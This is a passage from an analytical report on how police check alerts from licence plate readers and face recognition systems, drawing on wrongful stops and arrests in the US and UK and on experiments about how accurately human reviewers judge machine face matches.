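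Newell says the officers had time to verify the alert first. The stop came only minutes after the camera alert, and if the driver had been an armed killer, waiting would have been risky. But officers can often follow a car while a dispatcher phones the other department, and stopping a car on an interstate with guns drawn is also risky. She could also have been stopped again after I-94. A note in the dispatch log warned that it might be a while before the alert was cleared from Flock.

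Rental cars seem especially prone to this kind of error, because a rental company has a strong incentive to rent out a recovered car again and the next customer is unlikely to know about the theft. In Hercules, California, in November 2018, a plate reader flagged a rental car that was still on a hot list as stolen because police had not updated the list after recovering it. Sheriff's deputies held the driver, Brian Hofer, who chaired Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission, and his brother Jonathan at gunpoint. TheNewspaper.com's *California: Innocent Driver Sues Over License Plate Camera Arrest* reports that the brothers sued, alleging that the deputies had done nothing to verify the hit. The Institute for Justice lists a similar case from Greenville, South Carolina, in 2022, in which officers detained two women in a recovered rental vehicle.

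### Wrong and loose hot-list entries

Some database entries are wrong from the start, not just out of date. A driver named Dausman ended up in Colorado's database because a court clerk in Gilpin County confused his plate with a similar one while entering a warrant, according to Gadget Review's *Database Error Leaves Colorado Driver Facing Repeated Police Stops*. Police in Cherry Hills Village stopped him twice, then suppressed further alerts on his car in their own system. They could not remove the entry from the state database, so any other department in Colorado could still stop him.

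The village's police chief, Jason Lyons, said the cameras had alerted and officers "did what they were supposed to do". An officer who read Dausman's plate would have found that it matched, and one who queried the state database would have found an active entry. Someone had to compare that entry with the court's file to find the mistake.

After the first stop, the police had good evidence that the entry was wrong, but they had no way to correct it for everyone else. The Institute for Justice lists two more Colorado drivers, in Boulder and Jefferson counties, whom police stopped repeatedly because of mistaken hot-list entries. (It blames officers rather than a court clerk for the entry in Dausman's case too.)

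Other entries are wrong because they are incomplete. In June 2026, police in Plymouth, Minnesota, boxed in a Range Rover in a store's parking lot and detained Joel Feder, a car reviewer for the website The Drive, and his wife. The car was on loan from the manufacturer. Officers told him that the plate was stolen and that they had been tracking him for days with the Flock app, according to Tom's Hardware's *Flock cameras mistakenly track car reviewer over 'stolen' tags*. The mistake took about an hour to sort out. In FOX 9's *Flock camera error leads to Minnesota car reviewer being swarmed by cops*, a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota said Feder was lucky the officers had only put their hands on their guns.

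The stolen plate was 34 03 DTM, but someone had entered it as 34 DTM, without the two middle digits. Feder's plate was 34 10 DTM. In *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes an explanation of why the system treats this as a match. Police sometimes have only part of a plate at first, so they want an alert whenever the characters they have appear. Officers are then supposed to notice that they are looking for 34 DTM and seeing 34 10 DTM.

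Police have good reason to want partial matches, since a witness to a hit-and-run may remember only half the plate. But an entry with two digits missing fits up to 100 plates, of which at most one is right. Before stopping anyone, officers need to know that an alert from such an entry is only a reason to check further. In Plymouth, officers apparently treated the alert as a report about Feder's own plate.

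This case is also hard to blame on time pressure, because the police had days to compare Feder's plate with the theft report. Comparing it with the hot-list entry would have been less useful, since the entry no longer contained the digits that could have ruled him out. The officers might still have noticed that Feder's plate had two more characters than the entry, but they needed the original report to find out which plate was missing.

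A second car journalist, Tim Esterdahl, had a similar experience in Nebraska the same month, also in a Range Rover test car. The Institute for Justice describes both cases as misreads, but the larger problem, at least in Feder's case, was what someone had typed into the list. The institute also found cases where officers had entered several variations of one plate in case the cameras misread it. This catches more wanted cars, but any of those variations may be someone else's plate.

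### The right plate on the wrong car, and the wrong car altogether

A plate can be read and listed correctly but be on a car that has nothing to do with the crime. In another case that 2 Investigates describes, a thief swapped plates with an innocent driver without the driver's knowledge, and police in Piedmont, California, then held the driver at gunpoint. Officers could have noticed that the car did not match the record only if the record described a different kind of car.

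In November 2025, San Diego police were looking for a red Alfa Romeo after an attempted carjacking at gunpoint. They had no plate number and used a Flock feature that finds cars by make, model, colour and other visible details. It found a red Alfa Romeo that, according to the Institute for Justice, was five miles from the crime at the time. Officers arrested all three people in the car. One passenger, Hugo Parra, spent nearly a month in jail over the holidays before police realised their mistake.

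Police were looking for a man in a grey hoodie, and Parra was wearing a white one, according to Ars Technica's *Man jailed for a month despite Flock showing he was 5 miles* (2026). The case is now a lawsuit and far from resolved. Its central allegation is that the timestamp on the Flock image should have shown police that this was not the car they wanted. If that is right, the evidence that led police to Parra also cleared him, and they did not use the part that did.

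A description is much weaker evidence than a plate number, because many cars can share it. Suppose 50 cars in the area fit the description and nothing else sets them apart. Even if the software correctly identifies a car as a red Alfa Romeo, there is only a 2% chance that it is the one from the carjacking. Police need facts that distinguish between the 50 cars, such as where each was at the time. A witness's memory of a hoodie adds some evidence, but hoodies are common, and here the colour was wrong.

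The institute's list suggests that mistakes of this kind can keep people in jail for longer. Besides Parra, it includes Ladavius McNair, who spent 30 days in jail after police in Atlanta wrongly linked him to a road-rage shooting, and two Florida drivers who spent 12 and 13 days in jail. In each case, police had used camera images to connect a car to an earlier crime. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but longer detentions are plausible because these mistakes are harder to disprove. An officer can catch a misread by reading the plate, but someone whose car merely resembles the suspect's may have to prove where they were. Amadeus Purcell had a Wendy's receipt in his car to show police in Reidsville, North Carolina, when they accused him of reckless driving, but not everyone will have such evidence.

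### What Los Angeles found in two months

Individual cases cannot show how common each error is. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General came closer to measuring this by reviewing two months of alerts, from August to September 2025.

| Los Angeles police, August and September 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Plates read | 210,568,103 |
| Alerts from in-car cameras | about 50,180 |
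| Different plates in those alerts | 5,911 |
| Stolen vehicles recovered | 337 |
| Alerts with the right plate but a vehicle that was not stolen | 161 |
| Stops that led to arrests | 68 |
| Arrest stops with high-risk tactics | 46 |
| Pursuits | 9 |

Each plate triggered more than eight alerts on average, partly because several police cars at one scene can each scan the same vehicle.

The 161 alerts are the most useful figure here for judging human checks. In each case the plate matched the entry but the entry was wrong, so looking at the plate more carefully would not have caught the error.

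The inspector general gives late updates as an example of how this happens. A plate can stay on the list after police recover the car. A fresh database query will expose the error if only the patrol car's copy of the list is out of date. If the database is also out of date, officers need hit confirmation to find the error.

The 161 cars that were not stolen compare with 337 recoveries, or roughly one for every two cars that were stolen. They make up under 3% of the 5,911 plates, but police logged no action for most of those plates, so it is unknown from the log whether those cars were really stolen. Oak Park, Illinois, is the only place the Institute for Justice found that regularly publishes such errors. In a typical period there, police released the driver because of data problems in a third or more of the stops that followed a Flock alert. Oak Park counted stops and Los Angeles counted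 alerts, but neither figure suggests that bad records are rare.

404 Media's headline, *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People*, goes further than the inspector general did by implying that officers stopped these drivers. The article itself says police "investigated" 161 people, and the inspector general did not report how many of them were stopped. Some investigations may have been a query on the patrol car's computer, and others may have been a stop at gunpoint. The citywide total could also be higher than 161, because the inspector general described the data as incomplete and had no outcomes for alerts from roof-mounted cameras.

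404 Media also links the findings to the department's decision to let its Flock contract expire. But the 161 alerts came from in-car cameras made by another company, Axon. Changing suppliers may make sense for other reasons, such as privacy, but a new camera will also flag a recovered car that is still on the list.

Los Angeles officers used high-risk tactics in 46 of the 68 stops that led to arrests, or about two-thirds. These stops aren't direct evidence of how police treat innocent drivers, but officers choose their tactics before they know how a stop will end. The high rate therefore makes it more believable that the share of gunpoint stops in the Institute for Justice review reflects how police treat such alerts, and not just which stories reporters choose to cover.

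### Why Roseville's misreads did not become stops

Plate-reader cameras in Roseville, California, produced 1,427 alerts for stolen or felony vehicles in 2023 and 2024, of which 1,011 were misreads and 416 were correct matches. The Roseville Police Department says no misread led to a stop or arrest. Carscoops' *This California City's AI License Plate Cameras Were Wrong* (2026) summarises the records, which Business Insider obtained. The cameras confused similar characters, took blurry pictures and missed some vehicles. They repeatedly flagged one innocent driver because they read a 9 as an 8. In internal emails, supervisors complained of "blatant misreads", and a Flock product manager replied that he was "writing code as we speak".

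Flock does not dispute that Roseville had problems, but calls the city's setup unusual. Flock says the city asked for rear-facing cameras, mounted them higher and farther from traffic than the company usually recommends, and used older hardware. This plausibly explains blurry pictures and is a good reason not to apply the 71% to the roughly 6,000 communities that TechSpot estimates use Flock.

The Institute for Justice quotes Flock's claim that its cameras capture 93 of every 100 plates accurately. That claim is compatible with Roseville's 71%, because Flock's figure is a share of all plates and Roseville's is a share of alerts. The institute calculates that 7% of Flock's 20 billion monthly reads would be well over a billion errors. This is correct but sounds worse than it is, since most of those misreads never cause an alert.

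Roseville requires a dispatcher and then an officer to check the plate. This suits misreads well, because either of them can reject the alert before officers confront a driver. The low workload presumably helped too, since alerts averaged about two a day and a dispatcher had time to check each one properly. When seven in ten alerts are wrong, people also readily suspect that the next one might be.

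The department's record is impressive if it is accurate, but the figure of zero comes from the department itself. Even with no failures in 1,011 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%, by a standard statistical rule of thumb. That rule assumes the trials were independent, and these were not fully independent because some involved the same car. Officers would also have failed to find some of the flagged cars even if they had believed every alert, so human checking may not account for all of the avoided stops.

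Roseville's count of zero also covers only misreads. Some of the 416 correct matches may have been based on outdated records. The published figures do not show how often the originating agency told dispatchers that a car was no longer wanted, or whether officers ever stopped a driver because the agency gave the wrong answer.

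## Why did human review not prevent wrongful arrests after face matches?

An officer can check a plate alert by reading the plate, but checking a face match requires facts from outside the two pictures, such as where the person was at the time of the crime. Innocent people arrested after face matches could often supply such facts, but police usually considered this evidence only after the arrest. In one Florida case, an officer allegedly had such evidence beforehand and went ahead with the arrest anyway.

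One of the two ways police use face recognition is the retrospective search, in which an investigator tries to identify someone in a picture, often from a security camera. Software turns the face into a set of numbers called a template and gives it a similarity score against the template of each stored photograph. It then returns a candidate list, which ranks the closest faces. Wilding reports in *The rise of facial recognition policing* (2026) that UK police run more than 25,000 of these searches a month against over 19 million mugshots.

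In a live system, police draw up a watchlist of known people, a camera scans passers-by, and the software alerts officers when a face scores above a threshold against someone on the list. Most passers-by trigger no alert. A retrospective search returns the most similar faces in the database, whether or not the culprit is in it. The American Civil Liberties Union's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed over the Florida arrest, points out that if the culprit's photograph is missing, every match the search returns is wrong.

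### What the judges were told

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing from a Shinola watch store and held him for about 30 hours. Software had wrongly flagged his driver's license photo as a likely match for a man on the store's security video from 2018, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. Police had then put his photo in a line-up, and a witness had chosen him.

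Williams sued the city, its police chief and Detective Donald Bussa. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, he alleged that Bussa misled the magistrate who approved the arrest by leaving information out of the warrant application. The city settled without admitting liability, so no court decided whether this was true. The ACLU, which represented Williams, also says the lawsuit revealed that Detroit had no face recognition policy at the time. The witness, the detective and the magistrate could each have stopped the arrest, but the department had apparently never told its detectives how to test a match.

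A judge signed a warrant for Randal Reid's arrest on an application that did not mention face recognition. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error* describes how Detective Andrew Bartholomew of the Jefferson Parish Sheriff's Office in Louisiana investigated the theft of designer purses from a consignment shop. He got Reid's name from Clearview AI, a commercial face search service, but his sworn application attributed the identification to "a credible source." A Baton Rouge detective investigating a similar theft used the same identification to get a second warrant. Police in Georgia arrested Reid the day after Thanksgiving in 2022, and he spent six days in jail over crimes in a state he had never visited.

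Everyone after Bartholomew had less information than he did. The judge could have taken "a credible source" to mean an informant, but could also have asked who it was. The Baton Rouge detective had another agency's conclusion, and the two warrants could look like separate findings although both came from one search. The Georgia officers had an active warrant, and hit confirmation would not have helped them because Jefferson Parish would truthfully have confirmed that it was valid.

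The case against Reid fell apart after his lawyer, Tommy Calogero, pointed out physical differences between Reid and the man in the video. Bartholomew could have looked for those differences before he applied for the warrant. Phone records later placed Reid in Georgia. The sheriff's office paid $200,000 without admitting fault, so Reid's claim that it had no policy or training on face recognition was left undecided. The affidavit's wording is better established, and the office apparently used it more than once. According to Biometric Update, the office had obtained and later recalled warrants against two other people over the same theft. The same judge had signed those warrants too, again on the word of "a credible source".

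A judge can review only what the warrant application contains, and courts have begun to take such omissions seriously. Alain Vizcay Osorio alleges that a detective in Florence, Kentucky, had him jailed for check fraud in 2024 based only on a face match. In November 2026 a federal judge, Chad Meredith, refused to dismiss the lawsuit. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes him as saying that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also saw good reason to believe that Osorio would not have faced a warrant if the detective had fully explained how he reached his conclusion. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the ruling only allows the case to continue.

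### Robert Dillon and the 93% match

Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber from Fort Myers, Florida, sued in June 2026 over his arrest for allegedly trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home. Prosecutors have dropped the charges, having cleared him after he sent them text messages showing a normal working day, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*.

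His complaint names the people who handled the case between the incident in November 2023 and his arrest in August 2024. The account here of what they knew and did is based on his side's allegations.

| Person | What they had | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Officer David Cohill | The restaurant's security video | Photographed the screen with his phone, which gave low-resolution pictures of a turned, partly shadowed face |
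| Sergeant James Walters, Jacksonville Sheriff's Office | Probably those photographs, and the search results | Reported "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon, probably without any warning about image quality |
| Officer Scott O'Connell, lead investigator | The match, the manager's remark that the suspect was a regular customer, and a phone call in which Dillon said he had never been to the town and had a scar from his hairline to his nose | Told Dillon he was convinced it was him, then requested a line-up |
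| Brenda Wilson, restaurant manager | Six photographs, more than two months after the incident | Chose Dillon and wrote that she was 100% sure |
| Sarah Hinman, crime analyst | Plate-reader data on Dillon's two vehicles for three days | Found no sign of either vehicle in the county |
| Judge London Kite | An application with the score and the line-up result, but without the phone call, the plate search, the "regular customer" remark or the distance to Dillon's home | Signed the warrant |

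The plate search is weak evidence on its own, since a driver can miss the cameras or borrow a car. The manager's remark is much stronger evidence. Her identification carried weight because she knew the suspect as a regular customer, but a man who lives 300 miles away is unlikely to be one. If the suspect was a regular, she probably misidentified Dillon. O'Connell allegedly had all this information for more than six months before he applied for the warrant, so he would have had enough time to consider it.

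The lawyers argue that the figure of 93% led to everything that followed. The figure is a similarity score, which measures how close two templates are, not the probability that Dillon was the man in the video. Some systems report similarity on a scale of up to 1,000. To turn a score into a probability, an investigator would need to know how often strangers score that high, how many photographs the software searched and how likely they were to include the culprit.

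FACES, a face database that Florida police use, held over 38.5 million images in 2022. Suppose that 1 in a million photographs of strangers (an invented rate) scores 93% or more against a particular security picture. A search of the whole database would find about 38 wrong faces with such scores. If the culprit is also in the database and scores as high, each of these roughly 39 faces has, on average, about a 2.6% chance of being his. If he is not in the database, the chance is zero, but the wrong faces have the same scores. The top-ranked face deserves more attention than the 30th, but the investigator can't tell from its rank or score how likely it is to be the culprit's.

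### Why a line-up can repeat the error

When O'Connell applied for the warrant, he wrote that Wilson had chosen the same man that Walters had identified using face recognition. Wilson's choice depended heavily on Walters's match, so it added less evidence than the application suggested.

A face search looks through perhaps millions of people for those who most resemble the culprit, so if it picks the wrong man, he will probably be a lookalike. Police then show a witness his photograph among those of at least five other people, called fillers, whom they choose for a general resemblance. The lookalike probably resembles the culprit more closely than the fillers do, so a witness who remembers the culprit fairly well is likely to choose the lookalike. Phil Mayor, an ACLU lawyer, calls the result "a rigged lineup" in Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024).

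A line-up is much weaker evidence when the suspect came from a face search, because the search selects people who look like the culprit. Suppose, for illustration, that a witness always picks someone from a line-up of six, and picks the culprit 75% of the time when he is in it. If police suspect an innocent man because of a phone record, he should look no more like the culprit than the fillers do, so the witness will pick him about one time in six. The witness is then 4.5 times as likely to pick a guilty suspect as an innocent one. If the innocent man came from a face search, the witness might pick him 60% of the time, and the ratio drops to 1.25.

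If a suspect has a 20% chance of being guilty before the line-up and the witness picks him, that chance rises to about 53% when the suspicion had nothing to do with his face, but only to about 24% when it came from a face search. The witness's confidence does little to make the identification more reliable, because she may be quite sure that a lookalike resembles the man she remembers. A rejection is more useful because it gives police a good reason to drop the suspect.

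The ACLU counts 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States after face searches. In more than half of them, a witness picked the wrong person from a photo array. The true number of wrongful arrests is unknown, as it is for plate-reader stops.

Photographs of faces also leave out features that could have cleared people. Yu and Wessler, two ACLU lawyers, note that Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for carjacking in 2023 when she was eight months pregnant. The carjacker had not been visibly pregnant. Trevis Williams, whom New York police arrested in 2025, was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. Height and pregnancy are good tests because the software had not used them to select anyone.

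### When officers compare the pictures themselves

On 8 January 2026 (the date given in Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software*), police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his parents' home in Southampton. Thames Valley Police suspected him of a burglary in Milton Keynes, 100 miles away, because a search of police mugshots had matched him to security footage. The force says the arrest was based on "the investigating officers' own visual assessment" after the match, according to Wilding and Booth's *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*.

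The Thames Valley officers who compared the pictures and the Hampshire officers who made the arrest for them could have prevented Choudhury's arrest. Choudhury says he offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary. The Hampshire officers still took him into custody, where he waited almost ten hours to be interviewed and released. He says the man in the footage looked about ten years younger and had no beard, and that officers laughed when he asked if the picture looked like him. By his account, the officers who came to interview him said they knew from the pictures that he was not the suspect.

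Thames Valley Police has apologised for the distress and conceded to Choudhury that bias in the software may have played a part, but it denies that the arrest was unlawful. His claim for damages is unresolved. His solicitor writes in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* (Gould) that the mugshot was more than four years old. Police had it only because of an earlier wrongful arrest.

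If the force describes its procedure correctly, a human check took place and failed. The officers were comparing the suspect with someone whom software had selected for looking like him, and they knew the software had reported a match. In the experiment by Howard and colleagues, volunteers accepted more pairs as matches when the pairs were labelled "same person". The reported match may have influenced the officers in the same way, but they may simply have been careless or bad at comparing faces.

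Reviewers can also make mistakes without deferring to the software's ranking. Wilding reports that South Wales Police paid damages to a black man whom officers had wrongly arrested after the software ranked him 32nd on a candidate list. Someone presumably chose him for a reason other than his rank.

In a Maryland case, a bank investigator emailed a picture of a fraud suspect to a list of police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran a face search and sent back the name of Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma. Police in one county learned that face recognition had produced the name. According to Yu and Wessler, police in two other counties heard only that somebody had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's case. Detectives in this case also compared photographs and thought that she and the suspect looked similar, and she spent six months in jail.

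Relying on human review can lead police to accept worse output from the software. Wilding found that UK forces knew lower thresholds produced more false matches for women and people of colour, but lobbied to use them on the national database because they wanted more candidates. They argued that the risk was low because people would make the final decision. At certain settings, the rate of false matches was 5.5% for black faces, 4.0% for Asian faces and 0.04% for white faces, according to government-commissioned research that Wilding and Booth cite. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias until the week before.

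This is close to the false reassurance that Ben Green warned about, and the forces' argument is especially weak if their reviewers only look at the same two faces again.

### Detroit's settlement

Jacksonville Beach had a written rule that face search results are "strictly investigative leads", and UK guidance is similar. Such rules forbid an arrest on the match alone but leave open what else police need, so a line-up or another look at the pictures can seem to satisfy them. Detroit's agreement with Williams, in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024), is more specific:

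- Police may not make an arrest or request a warrant on a face match plus a line-up identification. They need additional independent and reliable evidence.
- Before a photo line-up, a supervisor must make sure there is reliable evidence against the suspect other than the match.
- Only people who saw the suspect in person may view a line-up. They see the photographs one at a time, from an officer who does not know which one shows the suspect, and nobody may tell them that police used face recognition.
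- Two examiners and a supervisor must approve a match before it goes to the investigator. The report must describe the picture's defects, and police must attach it to any warrant request.
- Two commanding officers must approve an arrest or warrant request in writing.

Detroit also paid Williams $300,000 and agreed to audit arrests and warrants that followed face searches between February 2017 and August 2023. If the audit found cases without independent evidence, police had to notify the prosecutor. The court can enforce the agreement until June 2028.

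The first two rules are probably the most valuable because they require the investigator to look for evidence other than the face. If Dillon's allegations are true, these rules would have blocked both the line-up and the warrant, since O'Connell had nothing else that pointed to Dillon. But the two examiners and the supervisor all look at the same pictures, so a close lookalike may fool all three.

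Detroit's facial recognition searches have fallen 91% since 2023, according to the OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes*, an AI-generated summary of news coverage. The settlement came in June 2024, so it may not explain the whole drop. The city's directive also limits searches to violent crimes and first-degree home invasions, which rules out a theft like the one at the Shinola store. Fewer searches should mean fewer false matches, but the figure doesn't measure how well detectives check the matches they still get.

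### Live recognition in London

London's Metropolitan Police reports a far better record with live cameras. In the year to September 2025, the cameras scanned more than three million faces and produced 10 false alerts, according to the force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). Officers did not stop four of the people wrongly flagged and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. They made 962 arrests overall, none because of a false alert. POST, the UK Parliament's research office for science and technology, counts 2,067 correct alerts out of 2,077, a precision of 99.5%.

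The officers who review each alert stopped six of the ten people whom the system had wrongly flagged. If a stop counts as accepting the alert, that is a false approval rate of 60%, but ten cases are too few for a reliable figure, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly nine-tenths. Officers may also have lost some of the other four people in the crowd instead of rejecting the match. The record seems to be due more to the software producing only ten false alerts, and to what officers did after they stopped someone, than to their first look at the pictures.

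False alerts are rare partly because the software ignores faces that score below a threshold (0.6 in some police systems, according to POST) and compares each face with a watchlist instead of a national mugshot database. The number of alerts per shift is also low. *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026) counts 180 deployments in 2024 and 231 in 2025, which implies roughly ten alerts per deployment. An officer assigned for the day to respond to ten alerts has time to look at each one. The published figures do not show how much this staffing helps, because no deployment used the same cameras with overworked reviewers.

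Having the person there probably matters more, because an officer can ask for a name or identification. If all goes well, an innocent person loses a few minutes. Choudhury, by contrast, had no contact with police until they arrested him. But asking first is not enough if the officer will not believe the answer. O'Connell phoned Dillon, who told him almost everything he needed to know, and O'Connell still sought a warrant.

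Stops can also last longer than the Met's figures suggest. In February 2024, before the reporting year, officers stopped Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist, after a false alert. They questioned him for more than 20 minutes and made him show identification, according to Wilding. Thompson and the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch challenged the Met's use of the cameras in court. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reports that the court found this use lawful.

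A system with a low false alert rate may still produce no useful alerts. By June 2026 the British Transport Police had scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations and received one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Liang reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026) that by September the total had passed 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000, and the system had still produced one false match and led to no arrests.

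Fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, also produced one false alert, from more than 470,000 passers-by. But the arrest rate there, given in the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*, was far higher than at the stations. The two systems produced false alerts at about the same rate per face scanned. The arrest rates differed because more people on the watchlist walked past the Croydon cameras and were recognised. At the stations, a reviewer who rejected every alert would have been right every time.

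### Ethnicity and watchlists

Eight of the Met's ten false alerts were of black people. According to BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, the force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether that is right depends on what share of the people scanned were black. If everyone scanned was equally likely to trigger a false alert, eight or more out of ten would occur by chance about once in 600 tries if 30% were black, and about once in 18 if half were.

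An imbalance can also arise without any bias in the software, because a false alert requires a lookalike on the watchlist. If black people are overrepresented on the list, black passers-by will probably trigger more of the false alerts. Garbett, a Green Party member of the London Assembly and an opponent of the technology, says police use the cameras disproportionately in areas with more black, Asian and mixed-ethnicity residents than the London average. People there are scanned more often, which gives them more chances of a false alert.

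Garbett also reports that nearly every watchlist is larger than the one before. As with hot lists, a longer list should produce more false alerts if nothing else changes. Wilding found hundreds of children, some as young as 12, on police watchlists.

The count of false alerts also leaves out people whom the system identified correctly but police had no reason to arrest. Garbett counts 925 people whom officers stopped in 2025 without taking further action, compared with 1,130 arrests. Some of the 925 were probably on the list for good reason, such as sex offenders who were obeying their court orders. Others may have been listed because of an outdated record.

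Big Brother Watch's *Man hauled to court after facial recognition mistook him for someone else* (April 2026) describes the arrest of a 59-year-old roofer at a live facial recognition deployment on suspicion of stealing £300 worth of IKEA furniture. Police held him for 24 hours and took him to court before he could clear his name. The campaign group blames face recognition and does not name the police force. It also asks how many innocent people police have put on watchlists. An officer could have caught the error by checking the roofer's identity if the camera confused him with somebody else, but the same check would only have confirmed the alert if police had put him on the watchlist by mistake.

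## How well can people check a machine's match?

Case files from wrongful arrests rarely show whether the officers who compared the photographs were careless, deferred to the software or could not tell two similar strangers apart. Experiments can better distinguish these causes, because researchers know which photographs show the same person and control what reviewers learn about the machine's answer.

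### Choosing from a candidate list

Passport offices compare new application photographs with old ones to catch people who apply under a second name. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people on this task in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*. For each applicant, commercial software searched more than a million Australian passport photographs and returned the eight most similar faces. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked face with an earlier photograph of the applicant. Participants had to pick out the applicant or say that none of the eight matched.

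Thirty-six students, with no time limit on each list, answered correctly on 45% of the lists for adults, 41% for adolescents and 39% for children. The earlier photographs of adults were almost ten years old on average, so the task was harder than comparing two recent pictures. But ageing can't explain why the students also did badly on lists that did not contain the applicant. White and colleagues attribute the errors to the search itself, because software that picks eight faces from a million finds closer lookalikes than a researcher choosing from a small collection. *Error Rates* is more than a decade old, and *Accuracy and fairness of facial recognition technology in real-world, low-quality police images* cites recent work suggesting that newer algorithms may make the reviewer's job even harder, because the wrong faces they return look more plausible.

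White and colleagues then gave a similar test, with 18 seconds per list, to 48 untrained people, 24 passport officers and 7 facial examiners, who specialise in suspected fraud. The untrained people got 47.6% right and the passport officers 48.1%. The officers checked about 60 such lists a day at work, and those with more years in the job did no better than the rest. Individual passport staff scored from 20% to 85%.

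The officers' score of 48% is poor. Someone who answered "none of them" every time would have scored 50%, though the comparison is a little unfair because that person would never catch a fraud.

The examiners got 69.1% right. They missed the applicant about as often as everyone else but picked the wrong face less often, which is the improvement that matters most to innocent people. With only seven examiners, the true average for people like them could plausibly be anywhere from the mid-50s to the mid-80s. The study also can't show whether they did better because of their training, because they discussed cases with colleagues, or because people good with faces tend to stay in that job.

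### False matches from real software

A reviewer checking an alert from a live camera usually has to judge one possible match rather than eight. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested people on single pairs that software had wrongly matched. They ran four commercial algorithms on photographs of about 2,000 people and selected pairs of strangers that each algorithm scored as very similar. Each of 801 untrained volunteers judged nine of these pairs and three pairs that showed the same person. The researchers did not tell the volunteers what the software had decided, so the results show how well people can judge the pairs on their own.

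Volunteers accepted 8.5% of the easiest pairs of strangers as the same person. These pairs would pass a threshold that lets through 1 in 1,000 comparisons of strangers, but not one that lets through 1 in 10,000. Volunteers accepted 21% of the hardest pairs, which would pass even a threshold of 1 in 100,000. The volunteers' sensitivity (d′) fell from 1.81 for the easiest pairs to 1.24 for the hardest. They also rejected a third of the true matches.

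This happens because a strict threshold removes the poor lookalikes and leaves the good ones. Edakoth and colleagues warn that strict settings therefore increase the risk in areas such as law enforcement. Reviewers are more likely to approve each false alert at a strict setting, but they approve fewer in total. Suppose software compares a million pairs of strangers. At a threshold of 1 in 1,000 it produces 1,000 false alerts, and reviewers like these volunteers would approve about 90 of them (8.5% of the 900 easiest, roughly 10% of the next 90 and at least 21% of the last 10). At a threshold of 1 in 100,000 it produces 10 false alerts, and they would approve two or three. The strict setting is therefore much safer for innocent people. But the study shows that organizations can't measure reviewers at a loose setting and assume they will catch the same share of errors at a strict one.

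Volunteers' errors also depended on the software. All four algorithms were about equally accurate, but the published d′ and criterion values imply that volunteers accepted about 17% of the hardest false matches from two of them and about 29% from another. A police force that compared only the algorithms' own error rates would miss this difference. However, each algorithm contributed just three pairs at each level of difficulty, so one or two exceptional lookalikes could account for much of the gap.

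These photographs were sharp, evenly lit and taken from the front. Reviewers are likely to do worse with images like the phone pictures of a screen that probably led to Robert Dillon's match. But Edakoth and colleagues chose the closest lookalikes in each range, so the average false match in that range should be somewhat easier to catch.

### What a shifted criterion means in practice

Reviewers usually know what the software decided. Howard and colleagues found that a "same person" label made people accept a match on less evidence (a lower criterion) but left d′ about the same. Suppose a system sends reviewers 190 correct and 200 false face alerts. If they behaved like the volunteers who saw no labels, they would approve 133 of the correct alerts and 38 of the false ones. If they behaved like those who saw "same person", they would approve about 137 and 50, so police would find about 4 more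 wanted people and be led to about 12 more innocent ones.

Howard and colleagues describe the shift as a full step on their seven-point scale, for example from unsure to leaning towards a match, which was the size of the effect in the middle of the scale. Across all the face pairs, the shift averaged 0.39 of a point and was statistically clear for only 6 of the 12. So a label mostly changes decisions about borderline pairs. But if a form offers only "match" and "no match", a small shift is enough to turn a doubtful reviewer's rejection into an approval.

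Warning reviewers not to trust the software may not help much. Before their test, Howard and colleagues asked some volunteers whether they trusted other people to identify a person, and asked others whether they trusted computers to do it. In the first group, 18% said they did not, compared with 8% in the second, but labels from either source had nearly identical effects.

Some deference is also reasonable. A reviewer who knows that the software is right 99 times in 100 has good reason to accept a borderline pair that the software has matched. But the approval then partly repeats the software's answer. If a detective tells a judge that the software identified the suspect and an officer confirmed it, the judge may count the same evidence twice.

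### Working with an accurate system

The labels in that experiment were right only half the time, far less often than good face recognition software. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, tested more realistic advice in five online experiments. Participants judged 84 pairs of faces on their own and then another 84 with the system's answer on the screen. The researchers based the answers on real software, which made no mistakes on these faces, so they reversed a few answers to create errors. In most experiments, they reversed the answers for the pairs that were hardest for the software.

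| System's answers | System alone | People before | People with system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very accurate | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Very accurate, with similarity scores | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| Accurate, and participants knew how accurate | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
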